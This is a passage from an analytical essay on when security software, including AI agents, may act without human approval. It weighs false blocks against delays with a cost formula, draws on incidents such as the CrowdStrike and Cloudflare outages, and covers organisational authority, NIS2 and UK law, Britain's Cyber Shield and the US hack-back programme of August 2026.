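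Whether software should install its own patches is less clear. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on six complicated flaws made public in spring 2026, too recently for the fixes to be in the training data. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that only 26 per cent of the patches were clean fixes. Another 20 per cent removed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, and more than a third of the patches in these two groups combined were fragile. The test may have been too harsh. 1Password, the researchers' employer, concedes in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* that the limits it set may have held the models back, and some runs deliberately gave them wrong information about the flaw.

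The case for letting software search code for flaws without supervision is much stronger than the case for letting it install the patches it writes. Searching a copy of the code disturbs nobody, so it needs very little authority. Installing a patch changes a system that people are using, and a patch can pass every automatic test and still break something.

### Opponents who cause the errors

The errors described so far are accidental, but an opponent can also cause them on purpose, to hide an attack or to turn the defence against its own users.

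An intruder can hide by influencing what the software learns as normal. As Morley explains, the activity of an intruder who is already present when the learning starts becomes part of the baseline, so the software later treats it as normal. An intruder who arrives afterwards can start with very little activity and increase it over weeks, so that each day looks much like the one before as the software updates its baseline. Ghanem cites a decade of research, catalogued by NIST, in which attackers evaded, poisoned or misdirected systems that learn in this way.

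If a company stops updating the baseline, it gets more false alarms each week because legitimate traffic changes. Zaro set thresholds to give 1 per cent false alarms on the earlier part of a five-day recording, and the rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent on the later part. Frequent updates, however, give an opponent more chances to shift the baseline. Morley suggests keeping old snapshots of the baseline for comparison and having people ask why it has changed, but he concedes that this does not remove the risk.

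The other approach is to provoke false blocks. If an opponent can make a customer's traffic resemble an attack, the defence cuts the customer off without the opponent having to break in. Playbooks have the same weakness, because anyone who knows the trigger can try to set it off. A low false-alarm rate offers little protection against this, because the 0.02 per cent in the example measures how often harmless traffic raises an alarm by chance, not how often an opponent can raise one deliberately.

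### What permission can depend on

An organisation that lets software act without human approval has to state the conditions, which can depend on the kind of threat, the kind of action or the strength of the evidence.

Playbooks tie permission to the kind of threat. Morley would also give separate authority for each class of abuse, such as password guessing or one type of flood. This works when an attack's signature is unlisted, or when an attack exploits an undisclosed flaw but then behaves in a familiar way. New behaviour fits no class unless the classes are very broad. Morley imagines one such class, covering anything odd in an encryption protocol, but placing a threat in a class that broad gives the software little information about it.

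Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ties permission mainly to the defensive action, so permission can cover an attack that nobody has named. Ghanem also starts from the action when deciding how much autonomy to allow, and considers how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can undo them, how urgent the action is, whether someone can verify the result, and how exposed the decision is to manipulation. Permission based only on the action sets no limit on how weak the evidence may be, and the software in the example could use it wrongly 2,000 times a day.

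Microsoft's 99 per cent threshold makes permission to act depend on the evidence, which in principle works for any threat, but it is hard to know how reliable the evidence is. In the example, fewer than one alarm in 20 is a real attack even when the anomaly score is higher than that of 99.98 per cent of harmless traffic. To find the true figure, an organisation has to check how often past alarms at that level were right, and past alarms may be a poor guide to a new kind of attack or to an opponent who is triggering alarms on purpose.

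Lohn and colleagues combined the last two conditions when they asked for thresholds that match the risk of each decision. A company might let software slow a connection when only one in 20 alarms is right, but require 99 in 100 to be right before the software locks someone out of every system they use.

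## What a wrong defensive action costs, and whether it can be undone

The amount of evidence software needs before acting depends partly on whether anyone can undo a mistake. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners let software act alone only if the action is reversible. But an action can be easy to reverse in one sense and impossible to reverse in another, so "reversible" needs a definition.

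### What makes an action reversible

Three measures together show how reversible an action is:

- **Time to restore:** how long it takes before the affected people and systems work as they did before.
- **Harm done before restoration:** what the interruption costs while it lasts.
- **Harm that restoration cannot repair:** what is still lost once everything works again.

Suppose security software wrongly isolates an accountant's laptop at ten in the morning and the help desk reconnects it at half past. The accountant loses half an hour's work and nothing else. Now suppose the software isolates the hospital server that sends blood-test results to the wards. Technicians might reconnect it just as quickly, but if a doctor has meanwhile treated a patient without seeing a crucial result, reconnecting the server does not undo the treatment. At a chemical plant, isolating a controller could trigger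 an emergency shutdown that ruins the batch in the reactor and takes days to recover from. The command is the same in all three cases, and it is clearly reversible only for the laptop. (A hospital with good paper procedures, or a plant whose controller runs safely on its own, would come off better.)

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt rules for self-driving cars to automated cyber defence. They count an automated action as reversible if the organisation can roll it back within a set time, such as a few minutes for an isolated machine. They also want organisations to rehearse the rollback, and to suspend the software's authority if a rehearsal fails or takes too long. This deals well with time to restore but not with the other two measures, because five minutes of isolation may be harmless in an office and dangerous in an operating theatre. They therefore also restrict which machines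 the software may act on.

Restoring a service can also take far longer than reversing the action that interrupted it. In May 2026 an automated system at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other firms' software on rented and owned machines. Google lifted the suspension nine minutes after the trouble began, TechRadar reports, but the outage lasted about eight hours, according to webhosting.today (2026). Railway's machines outside Google's cloud kept running throughout, but customers could not reach them. One customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, InfoQ (2026) reports, and lifting the suspension could not bring that business back to Railway. Google has not publicly explained why its system flagged the account, so the suspension may not have been a response to a suspected threat.

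### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software starts early in the Windows boot process and has deep access to the operating system. In 2024 the company released new versions of the program in stages, beginning with its own staff, and let customers stay a version or two behind. It also sent out updates as small files describing suspicious behaviour, but did not release these in stages.

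At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one of these files to collect data on possible new attack techniques, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains. The update was therefore part of the search for unknown threats. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces what went wrong:

1. The definition for this type of detection rule listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20.
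2. Tests missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted anything as the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. Earlier rules sent to customers had worked for the same reason.
3. One of the new rules did need a specific value there. An automatic checker approved it because the checker also assumed that there would be 21 inputs.
4. The program tried to read the missing value, reached into memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

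CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but some were at hospitals and airlines. Many kept crashing as they restarted and could not reliably download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online. Lawsuits followed, and the company now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

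The CrowdStrike crash shows that limiting software to harmless actions is not always enough. The file was for collecting data, the least drastic kind of defensive action, but it stopped the machine because the program that read it had enough access to crash Windows. No AI decided to send the file, and CrowdStrike states that this type of content is separate from the AI in its product. The crash was also not a false block, since the software had not mistaken anything for an attack.

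### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In the first week of December 2025, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. To protect customers who used it, Cloudflare's engineers began increasing how much of each request the filter could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte.

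They released that change gradually. During the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off, using a different system that sends changes to every server within seconds. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, turning off the tool triggered a bug that nobody had noticed for years, and many websites returned error pages.

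Cloudflare (2025) reports that the change was made at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50, and service was back at 09:12. The affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Undoing the change restored service almost at once because Cloudflare's servers kept running and could receive a correction. The machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike incident could not be restored this way.

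The security fix itself went out slowly, so a rushed release was not to blame. The engineers followed the standard procedure when they turned off the testing tool with an emergency switch designed to disable faulty rules, but they had never used the switch on that type of rule before. A company that relies on an off switch to make automated defence reversible should therefore test the switch on everything it might have to turn off.

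People, not an AI, made the decisions here too. Both outages happened because a change reached every vulnerable machine before anyone could see what it did to the first few, a problem that has little to do with who decides. Releasing changes in stages largely solves this, but it leaves the last customers unprotected for longer, and attackers often exploit a newly disclosed flaw within hours.

Cloudflare had already suffered an outage of just over two hours on 18 November, after another change spread across its whole network, and had not finished the improvements it planned in response. Later in December Cloudflare (2025) announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to stop single errors from spreading so widely. But Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage in February 2026 to an attempt, under the same programme, to replace a risky manual task with an automated one.

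### Automated responses that went wrong in 2026

An earlier Railway outage, in February 2026, was much closer to a false block. Over (2026) explains in *Incident Report* that the company had detected a new pattern of abuse and introduced anti-fraud rules that also matched legitimate customers' programs. Railway's enforcement system shut those programs down, including databases, and prevented them from restarting. Railway was releasing the rules in stages, so the error reached less than 3 per cent of its fleet.

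A Microsoft Defender error spread more widely but was easier to reverse. After an update on 30 April 2026, Defender began flagging as malware certain DigiCert root certificates, which help computers decide which websites and programs to trust. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that some administrators found trusted certificates missing from their machines. Hanspal (2026) told DigiCert's customers in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* that a corrected update should restore them automatically. IT teams still lost the time they spent checking whether the alarm was real.

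### Weighing a false block against a delay

Waiting can also do harm, and a series of outages in the United States in November 2026 revived the argument about how much disruption to accept for the sake of defence. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the National Security Agency's internal network was disrupted for three days after staff patched PHP, a common programming language, and some systems failed to restart properly. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to outages at several large banks.

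Nobody has said that these patches were automated responses, and the outages may have had less in common than their timing suggests. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, notes that JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, and quotes experts who doubt that AI was responsible. Still, there is far more to patch than before. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*.

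Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that Representative Jim Himes accepts that rapid patching could cause more outages but considers it vital. In Forlini's article, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The comparison leaves open how serious a threat must be to justify the disruption. For an automated response, a short calculation gives an answer.

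Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *C* the cost of a false block, and *L* the loss that waiting for a person's approval would allow. If the software acts at once, the threat turns out to be false with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it waits, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

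**p > C ÷ (C + L)**

The figures below are illustrative.

| Case | C | L | Act without approval above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | £200 | £50,000 | 0.4% |
| Payment server | £500,000 | £2 million | 20% |
| Payment server, with an analyst who decides within minutes | £500,000 | £50,000 | 91% |
| Office laptop, if only one real threat in 100 would cause the £50,000 loss | £200 | £500 | 29% |

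A detector whose alarms are right less than 5 per cent of the time could therefore isolate the laptop in the first row but not the payment server. If 0.4 per cent of alarms are right, the company expects about 249 false blocks for every real attack it stops. Those blocks cost £49,800, slightly less than the £50,000 saved by stopping the attack.

The lower two rows show how easy it is to overstate *L*. It covers only the extra loss during the wait, not data that thieves have already copied. A fast night shift shortens that wait, which gives a company much less reason to let software act alone. *L* also has to be an average over all real threats, including the many that would have come to nothing, rather than the cost of the worst imaginable attack.

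The formula also assumes that disruption costs something only when the threat is false. In practice, disconnecting the payment server stops payments during a real attack too. Railway had this problem later in February, while defending itself against a real attack. Saraceno and Walton report that about 2,700 active endpoints had errors while the company introduced a new traffic filter, and that the filter briefly blocked some legitimate users in Asia. If the disruption costs £500,000 (*C*) whether or not the attack is real, the threshold becomes *C* ÷ *L*, which is 25 per cent for the payment server. The threshold changes much less for the laptop.

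The person choosing the threshold may also consider the risk to their own job. Paul Nguyen, who runs the security company Permiso, told CRN that people who take down the chief executive's email worry about being fired. If the company punishes false blocks but treats a slow response as bad luck, its analysts will probably set the threshold higher than the company's own losses justify.

### Costs the formula leaves out

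Many of the people who suffer from a false block have no say in it. If shops that depend on the payment server lose another £1.5 million while it is offline, *C* becomes £2 million and the threshold rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Outsiders can also suffer when the software waits, for example if a thief steals their card details, so counting everyone's losses could raise or lower the threshold. But a company has little financial reason to count outsiders' losses unless it has to pay compensation or expects to lose business.

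The calculation also treats each false block as a separate event, but a faulty rule can make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose one update wrongly isolates 10,000 laptops at a company whose help desk can reconnect 20 an hour. The last employee would wait 500 hours, or nearly three weeks, even if the help desk worked around the clock, so the average cost would be far more than £200 per laptop. A faulty update can also disable several organisations that rely on each other as backups. A hospital whose systems go down can normally send ambulances to the next hospital, but not if the same update has disabled that one too.

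Staged release is very important for automated responses because a number of mistakes that would be tolerable over a year can be intolerable if they all happen in one morning.

Some harms, such as a death after a delayed diagnosis, have no agreed price. An organisation can assign them a monetary value, as transport planners do for road deaths, or it can forbid actions that could cause them, even when the formula recommends those actions. If it does neither, the formula in effect counts these harms as zero.

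### Separate rules for reversible actions

Because the harm from a wrong action is hard to estimate, several writers would base permission on whether the action is reversible. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that policy should separate reversible from irreversible actions, and criticises blanket requirements for a human in the loop because they treat patching an isolated system like a lethal strike. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* makes quick rollback one of four conditions for automated defence, along with knowledge of the affected system, a narrow scope, and explanations that the security team can understand.

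Kang and colleagues turn the distinction into three tiers. Software that only gives advice needs the fewest controls. Software that takes reversible actions needs, among other things, a log, a way for people to override it, and a rehearsed rollback. Software that revokes credentials or quarantines data belongs to the highest tier, which also requires formal authorisation and independent validation.

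Reversible actions are useful against unknown threats mainly because a defender can act on weak evidence when mistakes are easy to correct, as with isolating an office laptop for an hour. But waiting can also be irreversible. As Hutchins pointed out, a company can't "un-ransom" its network. Requiring approval for every irreversible action prevents some permanent harm by the defender, but may let an attacker do permanent harm in the meantime.

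The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that many small reversible actions can add up to an irreversible one.

Kang and colleagues describe a company whose clocks drift out of step during maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The security software mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. Kang and colleagues treat this revocation as a single high-impact action, which a policy could reserve for people. But software allowed to suspend one account at a time could cause the same lockout through thousands of suspensions. Each could be reversed within a minute, unless the software also suspended the administrators who could restore the accounts, in which case none could be reversed quickly. Repeated short actions can also cause a long outage, as when the software renews a one-hour isolation 48 times and keeps systems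 offline for two days.

A policy can address this by applying the three measures to the combined effect of the software's actions as well as to each action. In the lockout example, Kang and colleagues criticise the lack of a cap on how much the software could affect, and suggest milder responses such as slowing login attempts or asking people to prove their identity again. But a cap also limits the defence against real attacks. If the software may suspend only 50 accounts an hour and an intruder has taken over 300, the intruder still controls 250 at the end of the first hour unless a person steps in.

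## Who can grant authority inside an organisation's own network

A limit such as 50 account suspensions an hour is valid only if the person who set it had the authority to do so. In most organisations, this authority passes from the owner to a board, a security chief, a team and often an outside company before any software acts on it. At each step, someone might delegate more authority than they have.

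### Authority, access and autonomy

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), a guide for security chiefs, defines authority as what an AI agent may do, and autonomy as how independently it may do it. (An agent is software that works towards a goal and chooses its own steps.) Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. It can safely read every mailbox, but a wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. A company might therefore let the agent read mail on its own but delete a message only after a person agrees. The agent would then have authority to do both, but much less autonomy in deleting than in reading.

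Authority is easily confused with capability, which is what the software is technically able to do, and with access permission, which is what other systems let its account do. An administrator in a hurry might give the phishing agent's account full control of every mailbox. The agent could then forward the chief executive's mail to anyone, even though nobody with the authority to approve that had done so. An organisation can also grant authority without having the capability to use it. A board may approve the isolation of any infected server, and the team may discover during an attack that a third of the servers lack the software to do it.

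Zeltser advises security chiefs to record what each agent may do and who answers for it, then enforce those decisions through the tool's settings. Without a record, he warns, a team has to reconstruct the permissions from settings, written procedures and people's memories. Settings are poor evidence of a decision, because a factory default looks the same as a deliberate choice. Many organisations have little other evidence. Bromiley (2026) found in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that 39 per cent used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy.

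### From the owner to the software

A furniture retailer might have an online shop and an outside firm that monitors its network at night. The retailer owns its laptops, so it may disconnect them whenever it likes. It has less authority over devices it doesn't own, such as the phones on which some employees read work email. It may stop those phones from connecting, but it may not erase the family photographs on them unless the employees have agreed.

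The board runs the company on the owners' behalf. It can't consider individual alerts, so it gives the security chief a budget and the right to act within certain limits. It may keep a few decisions for itself, such as whether to close the online shop in December. A board is entitled to delegate in this way, but it may not know what has happened as a result. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, describes executives as governing a function they cannot fully see. Bromiley found that 50 per cent of security leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36 per cent of practitioners. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same companies, so differences between their employers may explain part of the gap.

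The security chief can delegate only the authority the board has granted. A security chief who may isolate any office laptop can let the night analyst or software do it. But if closing the online shop needs the chief executive's agreement, the security chief cannot approve a playbook that closes it automatically, however reliable the detector is.

Whoever can properly order an action by hand can usually authorise software to take it, whether or not anyone has seen the attack before. Permission to isolate a laptop, for example, has to come from someone with authority over the laptop, and a new kind of attack doesn't change who that is. It does make it harder for that person to understand what they are permitting. They can judge the response to a catalogued attack by how it worked last time, but for an unknown one they have to rely on the detector's record and on a limit to the damage the automated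 response can do. Legitimacy requires a good reason as well as authority, and a security chief who approves automatic isolation without asking how often the alarms are right has only the authority.

Many companies add another link by hiring outsiders. Crowley found that they often outsource monitoring, either to cover nights and weekends or to have alerts sorted before they reach staff. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 85 per cent of security professionals preferred to buy new security operations centre capabilities as a managed service.

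The retailer's night-time provider may have an administrator account that can isolate machines. If its contract covers only monitoring and alerts, the provider exceeds its authority by isolating a server, even if that was the right decision. If the contract covers response, it should list the machines the provider may act on and the actions it may take. Under agency law, the provider generally also needs the retailer's consent before passing this discretion to a subcontractor.

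Software is the last link in the chain of authority and, unlike the other links, it can't take on a duty or be dismissed. Authorising software means deciding in advance that some of its actions will count as the organisation's own. Trent (2026), in *Don't Anoint the Agents*, warns that delegating a task does not delegate the accountability for it. According to CyberMaterial, the NCSC similarly wants organisations to settle, before they deploy an agent, who owns it, who approves its access and who monitors it.

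### A vendor's update and a neighbour's protection

Suppose the retailer buys security software that only raises alerts. The vendor then releases an update that turns on automatic blocking, and mentions this near the end of the release notes. Two days later the software wrongly blocks the stock-control system.

The vendor had no authority over the stock-control system beyond what the retailer gave it, so it could not authorise the change by itself. The retailer had agreed to receive updates, and the vendor might point to a contract clause that allows it to add features. That clause is a weak basis for blocking, because nobody who understood how a false block would harm the retailer was asked to accept that risk. If an administrator clicked "accept", it matters whether that administrator could have ordered the same blocks by hand.

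There is a reasonable case for turning such protection on by default, because small firms may never change a setting and a feature that starts switched off will protect few of them. A vendor can respect both concerns by giving clear notice, first running the feature in shadow mode (where it records what it would have blocked without blocking it), and making it easy to turn off. If the retailer then knowingly leaves it on for six months, it has in effect agreed.

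Customers may not be checking, though. In Bromiley's survey, 47 per cent of respondents trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. An administrator who leaves Microsoft's attack disruption on without reading the setup instructions is in much the same position as the retailer.

Shared services raise a different problem, because blocking an attack on one customer can cut off another. For example, two shops might rent space on one server and share an internet address. If criminals flood the first shop with traffic, the hosting company's software might respond by discarding everything sent to that address. This protects the rest of the host's network but takes both shops offline.

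The first shop can agree to lose its own traffic but not its neighbour's. The host owns the server, and its contract with the second shop may let it interrupt service to protect the platform. Any authority to cut off the second shop comes from that contract, and the first shop can't extend it by paying for more aggressive protection. If the host can filter the flood or move the first shop to another address, it has little excuse for taking both shops offline.

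A company's automated action can affect people who have no contract with that company. When Google's automated system suspended Railway's account in May 2026, it also cut off Railway's customers. Google's right to suspend the account came from its agreement with Railway, and whether the customers had accepted that risk depended on their own terms with Railway. There is no such chain of contracts when a defence reaches machines whose owners have agreed to nothing.

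### Permissions that attackers don't need

Attackers can skip all of this. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Heaton's *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (2026) repeats the article's examples of what delays defenders, who have to get money to replace an old server, persuade someone to find a time for patching, and win approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break.

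Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports two reasons Chismon gives why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or the malware contacts its operator, but defensive work often has no such signal. Attackers also lose little when an attack fails, whereas defenders work on live systems and may cause the disruption they hoped to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that a botched defence that takes down the company's systems would seem to some board members much like an attack, except that they can't reprimand an attacker.

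This explains well why defenders need permission, but it doesn't show that they need it separately for every action. A security chief who agrees in advance to one-hour isolation of office laptops has also weighed the action. Chismon leaves some room for advance approval. He offers a framework for judging the risk of automating a task from its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and suggests starting with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports. He thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy.

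Heaton's more practical lesson is that a company held back by slow approvals should fix its approval process. A director can agree to a patching window in an afternoon, which is not something a security product can provide.

### What the law says about approval

The EU's NIS2 directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Under Article 20, their management bodies must approve the organisation's cyber-security measures, oversee how it carries them out, and take training. Member states must also make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches of the rules. Because NIS2 is a directive, these duties take effect through national laws. The Dutch law, one of the newest, includes obligations on board-level governance, according to Clyde & Co's *Dutch Cybersecurity Act enters into force on 15 August 2026* (2026).

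The measures a board must approve include incident handling, which covers containment. A board that approves a policy allowing software to isolate laptops has therefore probably met Article 20's requirement for that response. If the approved policy does not cover automation, it is doubtful whether the board has agreed to let software act. The directive's preamble encourages the use of AI to detect and prevent attacks, but no article covers who may allow a response without human approval.

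Britain has no equivalent duty in force. Its 2018 regulations require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, but let each operator decide who approves them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update those regulations, reached committee stage in the House of Lords in September 2026. NCC Group (2026) expects it to become law in early 2027, and ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects its main provisions to take effect only around 2028.

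An amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would make senior executives liable for certain failures they consented to or connived at. For now, board responsibility is partly voluntary. Companies that sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge, launched in July, promise to make cyber security a board-level responsibility, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) explains.

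The United States has no single counterpart, but New York's financial regulator has a fairly specific rule. Banks, insurers and other firms it licenses must have a written security policy, which a senior officer or the governing body must approve at least once a year. The largest must also run endpoint detection and response software, unless their security chief approves an equivalent in writing. Such software can usually isolate machines, but the rule does not specify who may let it do so automatically.

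Morley argues that regulation assumes a person made the decision. That is true of these rules, but the decision they require is about a policy or a set of measures, and a person can make it months before an attack. The rules leave boards free to authorise automated response but give them almost no help in deciding how far it should go.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

The British government wants AI agents to defend government networks and critical infrastructure, which would go much further than isolating laptops. Under its Cyber Shield programme, "red" agents would search those networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Officials first mentioned the programme in April 2026 and described it in more detail in July.

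The agents are supposed to work under their owners' control and authority, according to a summary on Conventus Law. IT Pro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* adds that the systems' owners would authorise significant changes in real time. That would put the decision in the right place, since authority over a network begins with its owner.

Other parts of the plan make it less clear who can grant authority. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes agents that work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. It also reports that the agents could run national-level operations either on behalf of the UK or under the authority of individual organisations. The details reported so far do not settle whose decision would prevail if a national operation called for isolating a controller that a water company wanted to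 keep connected.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six things the system would need:

- AI reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems
- agents that can communicate securely across organisations
- automatic discovery and mitigation of flaws
- real-time sharing of information about attackers
- scanning of important British internet addresses
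- rapid national measures, such as blocking malicious domains

Automated scanning is already under way in some form, according to The Record, and the NCSC's Protective DNS service stops public bodies' computers from reaching known malicious domains. Fully autonomous repair does not exist, and the NCSC accepts that some functions need "significant progress in research". The need for reliable and explainable AI matters most for authority, because an owner has little basis for authorising software to make major changes if nobody can predict or explain its behaviour. The July plan had no timetable, but Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the aim is to have the capability operating within five years.

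Security practitioners mostly welcomed the idea but doubted it would work as described. Michael Adjej of Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep most of the relevant organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that many break-ins result from weak passwords and poor configuration rather than the kind of flaw an agent would flag. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on all the weaknesses the agents found, and told IT Pro that a move towards "ungoverned AI without clear oversight" would not be progress. All three work for security companies, but their doubts are plausible, since an owner who takes months to approve a patch may be slow to authorise an agent that installs patches too.

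### How many organisations let software act alone

Governments seem to have given AI very little freedom to defend networks so far. For *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (October 2026), Nayak, Malik and colleagues looked for a government defence system that chose its own targets and actions without approval for each one. On a close reading, every publicly disclosed system they found detected threats and raised alerts while an analyst kept authority over each action, so they had to invent a system for their comparison.

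The evidence for this finding is thin. It is a single sentence in a paper about cyber weapons, with three examples and no explanation of how the authors searched. One example, the NSA's Turbine, is an odd example of defence because, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, it managed malware that the agency had planted on other people's computers. Secret systems may also work differently. The finding covers only AI, so it is compatible with services such as Protective DNS, which blocks known threats without asking an analyst each time.

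Companies are cautious too, but surveys differ on how cautious. The table compares surveys by Darktrace and Bromiley with one commissioned by the vendor Prophet Security and described in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Organisations that let AI act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | more than 1,500 | 14% allow some independent remediation |
| Kohgadai | 250 | 43% (30% for low-risk actions only, 13% for medium-risk actions too) |
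| Bromiley | 536 | 7% of those using AI call it fully autonomous |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Darktrace's respondents had to choose between AI that can act independently and AI that acts with human approval. A company that automates the isolation of laptops but requires approval for everything else could have picked either. Kohgadai captures that arrangement better because it separates actions by risk. However, Kohgadai's figures probably describe only the organisations already using AI, about 100 of the 250.

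Darktrace also found that 18 per cent of security chiefs thought their AI could act independently, compared with 9 per cent of threat analysts. Darktrace suggests that the analysts have the more realistic view. If so, some of the people responsible for granting authority overestimate how much their software has, which is less dangerous than underestimating it.

More organisations seem willing to automate their response to attacks than actually do so. Torq (2026), which sells security automation, reports that only 3 per cent of respondents want human approval for everything. It also reports that 72 per cent are comfortable with autonomous AI for incidents of up to medium severity, but only 37 per cent use AI to contain attacks.

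These surveys all covered only AI, so they understate how common automated response is. Antivirus software has deleted files without human approval for decades, including at companies that would not let an AI agent act alone. The published figures also do not separate known attacks from unknown ones. The closest evidence is Bromiley's finding that 49 per cent of respondents were confident in decisions AI made without review when classifying threats, but only 29 per cent when it was looking for unusual behaviour, which may be the only early sign of an unknown attack.

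## Who can authorise defence that reaches other people's systems

Suppose an intruder copies the furniture retailer's customer database to a rented server in another country. The intruder's malware contains the server's password, so the retailer's security software could log in and delete the stolen files within seconds. Although the retailer owns the files, it doesn't own the server, so nobody in the company, not even the board, can authorise the software to log in.

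This kind of response is called hacking back. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, contrasts it with the lawful measures many organisations take on their own networks, such as monitoring traffic and blocking anything malicious. The retailer's software is allowed to block every connection from the foreign server because it does so on the retailer's own equipment.

### What computer misuse law forbids

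The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to access a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 does much the same. In Britain, knowingly gaining unauthorised access can bring up to two years in prison, and impairing a computer's operation up to ten years. Neither act makes an exception for a victim who enters the attacker's machine. Permission has to come from whoever is entitled to control access to that machine, so the retailer's staff could be committing a crime even if they touched only their own files there.

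A second Lawfare article, from May 2026, warns that employees of a company that strikes back could go to federal prison. Anyone who suffers damage or loss can also sue under the American act, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026).

The rule protects innocent people as well as criminals. Schneier (2026), in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, calls hacking back "an incredibly dumb idea". He regards counterattack as a wartime tactic that becomes vigilantism in peacetime, and points out that the machine a company strikes may belong to another victim. If the thieves had hijacked a dentist's computer to store the retailer's data, the retailer's software would be deleting files on the dentist's computer. The dentist may never have heard of the retailer, whereas a false block at least affects people who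 deal with the company in some way.

The retailer can still ask the hosting company to switch off the server. The host owns it and may switch it off under its contract with the customer who rented it. Asking the host is slower than hacking back, and some hosts ignore such requests, which is a large part of why companies want the law to change.

### The American programme of August 2026

Since at least 2013, people in industry have proposed letting victims strike back. One idea is to revive letters of marque, the licences governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in August 2025 to let the president issue them to defend critical infrastructure. Congress had not acted on it by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* (2026).

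In March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversaries' networks. The law firm WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) concluded that the rules on hacking back had not changed. The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation* (2026) reported that senior officials also denied considering letters of marque, or letting companies carry out attacks on the government's behalf.

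Five months later the president ordered something very close to the second of these. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum signed on 12 August, creates a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them. An operation goes through these steps:

1. A company proposes it to the National Coordination Center, a federal body, using threat information from other businesses or from government agencies.
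2. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, review the proposal and consult each other. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.
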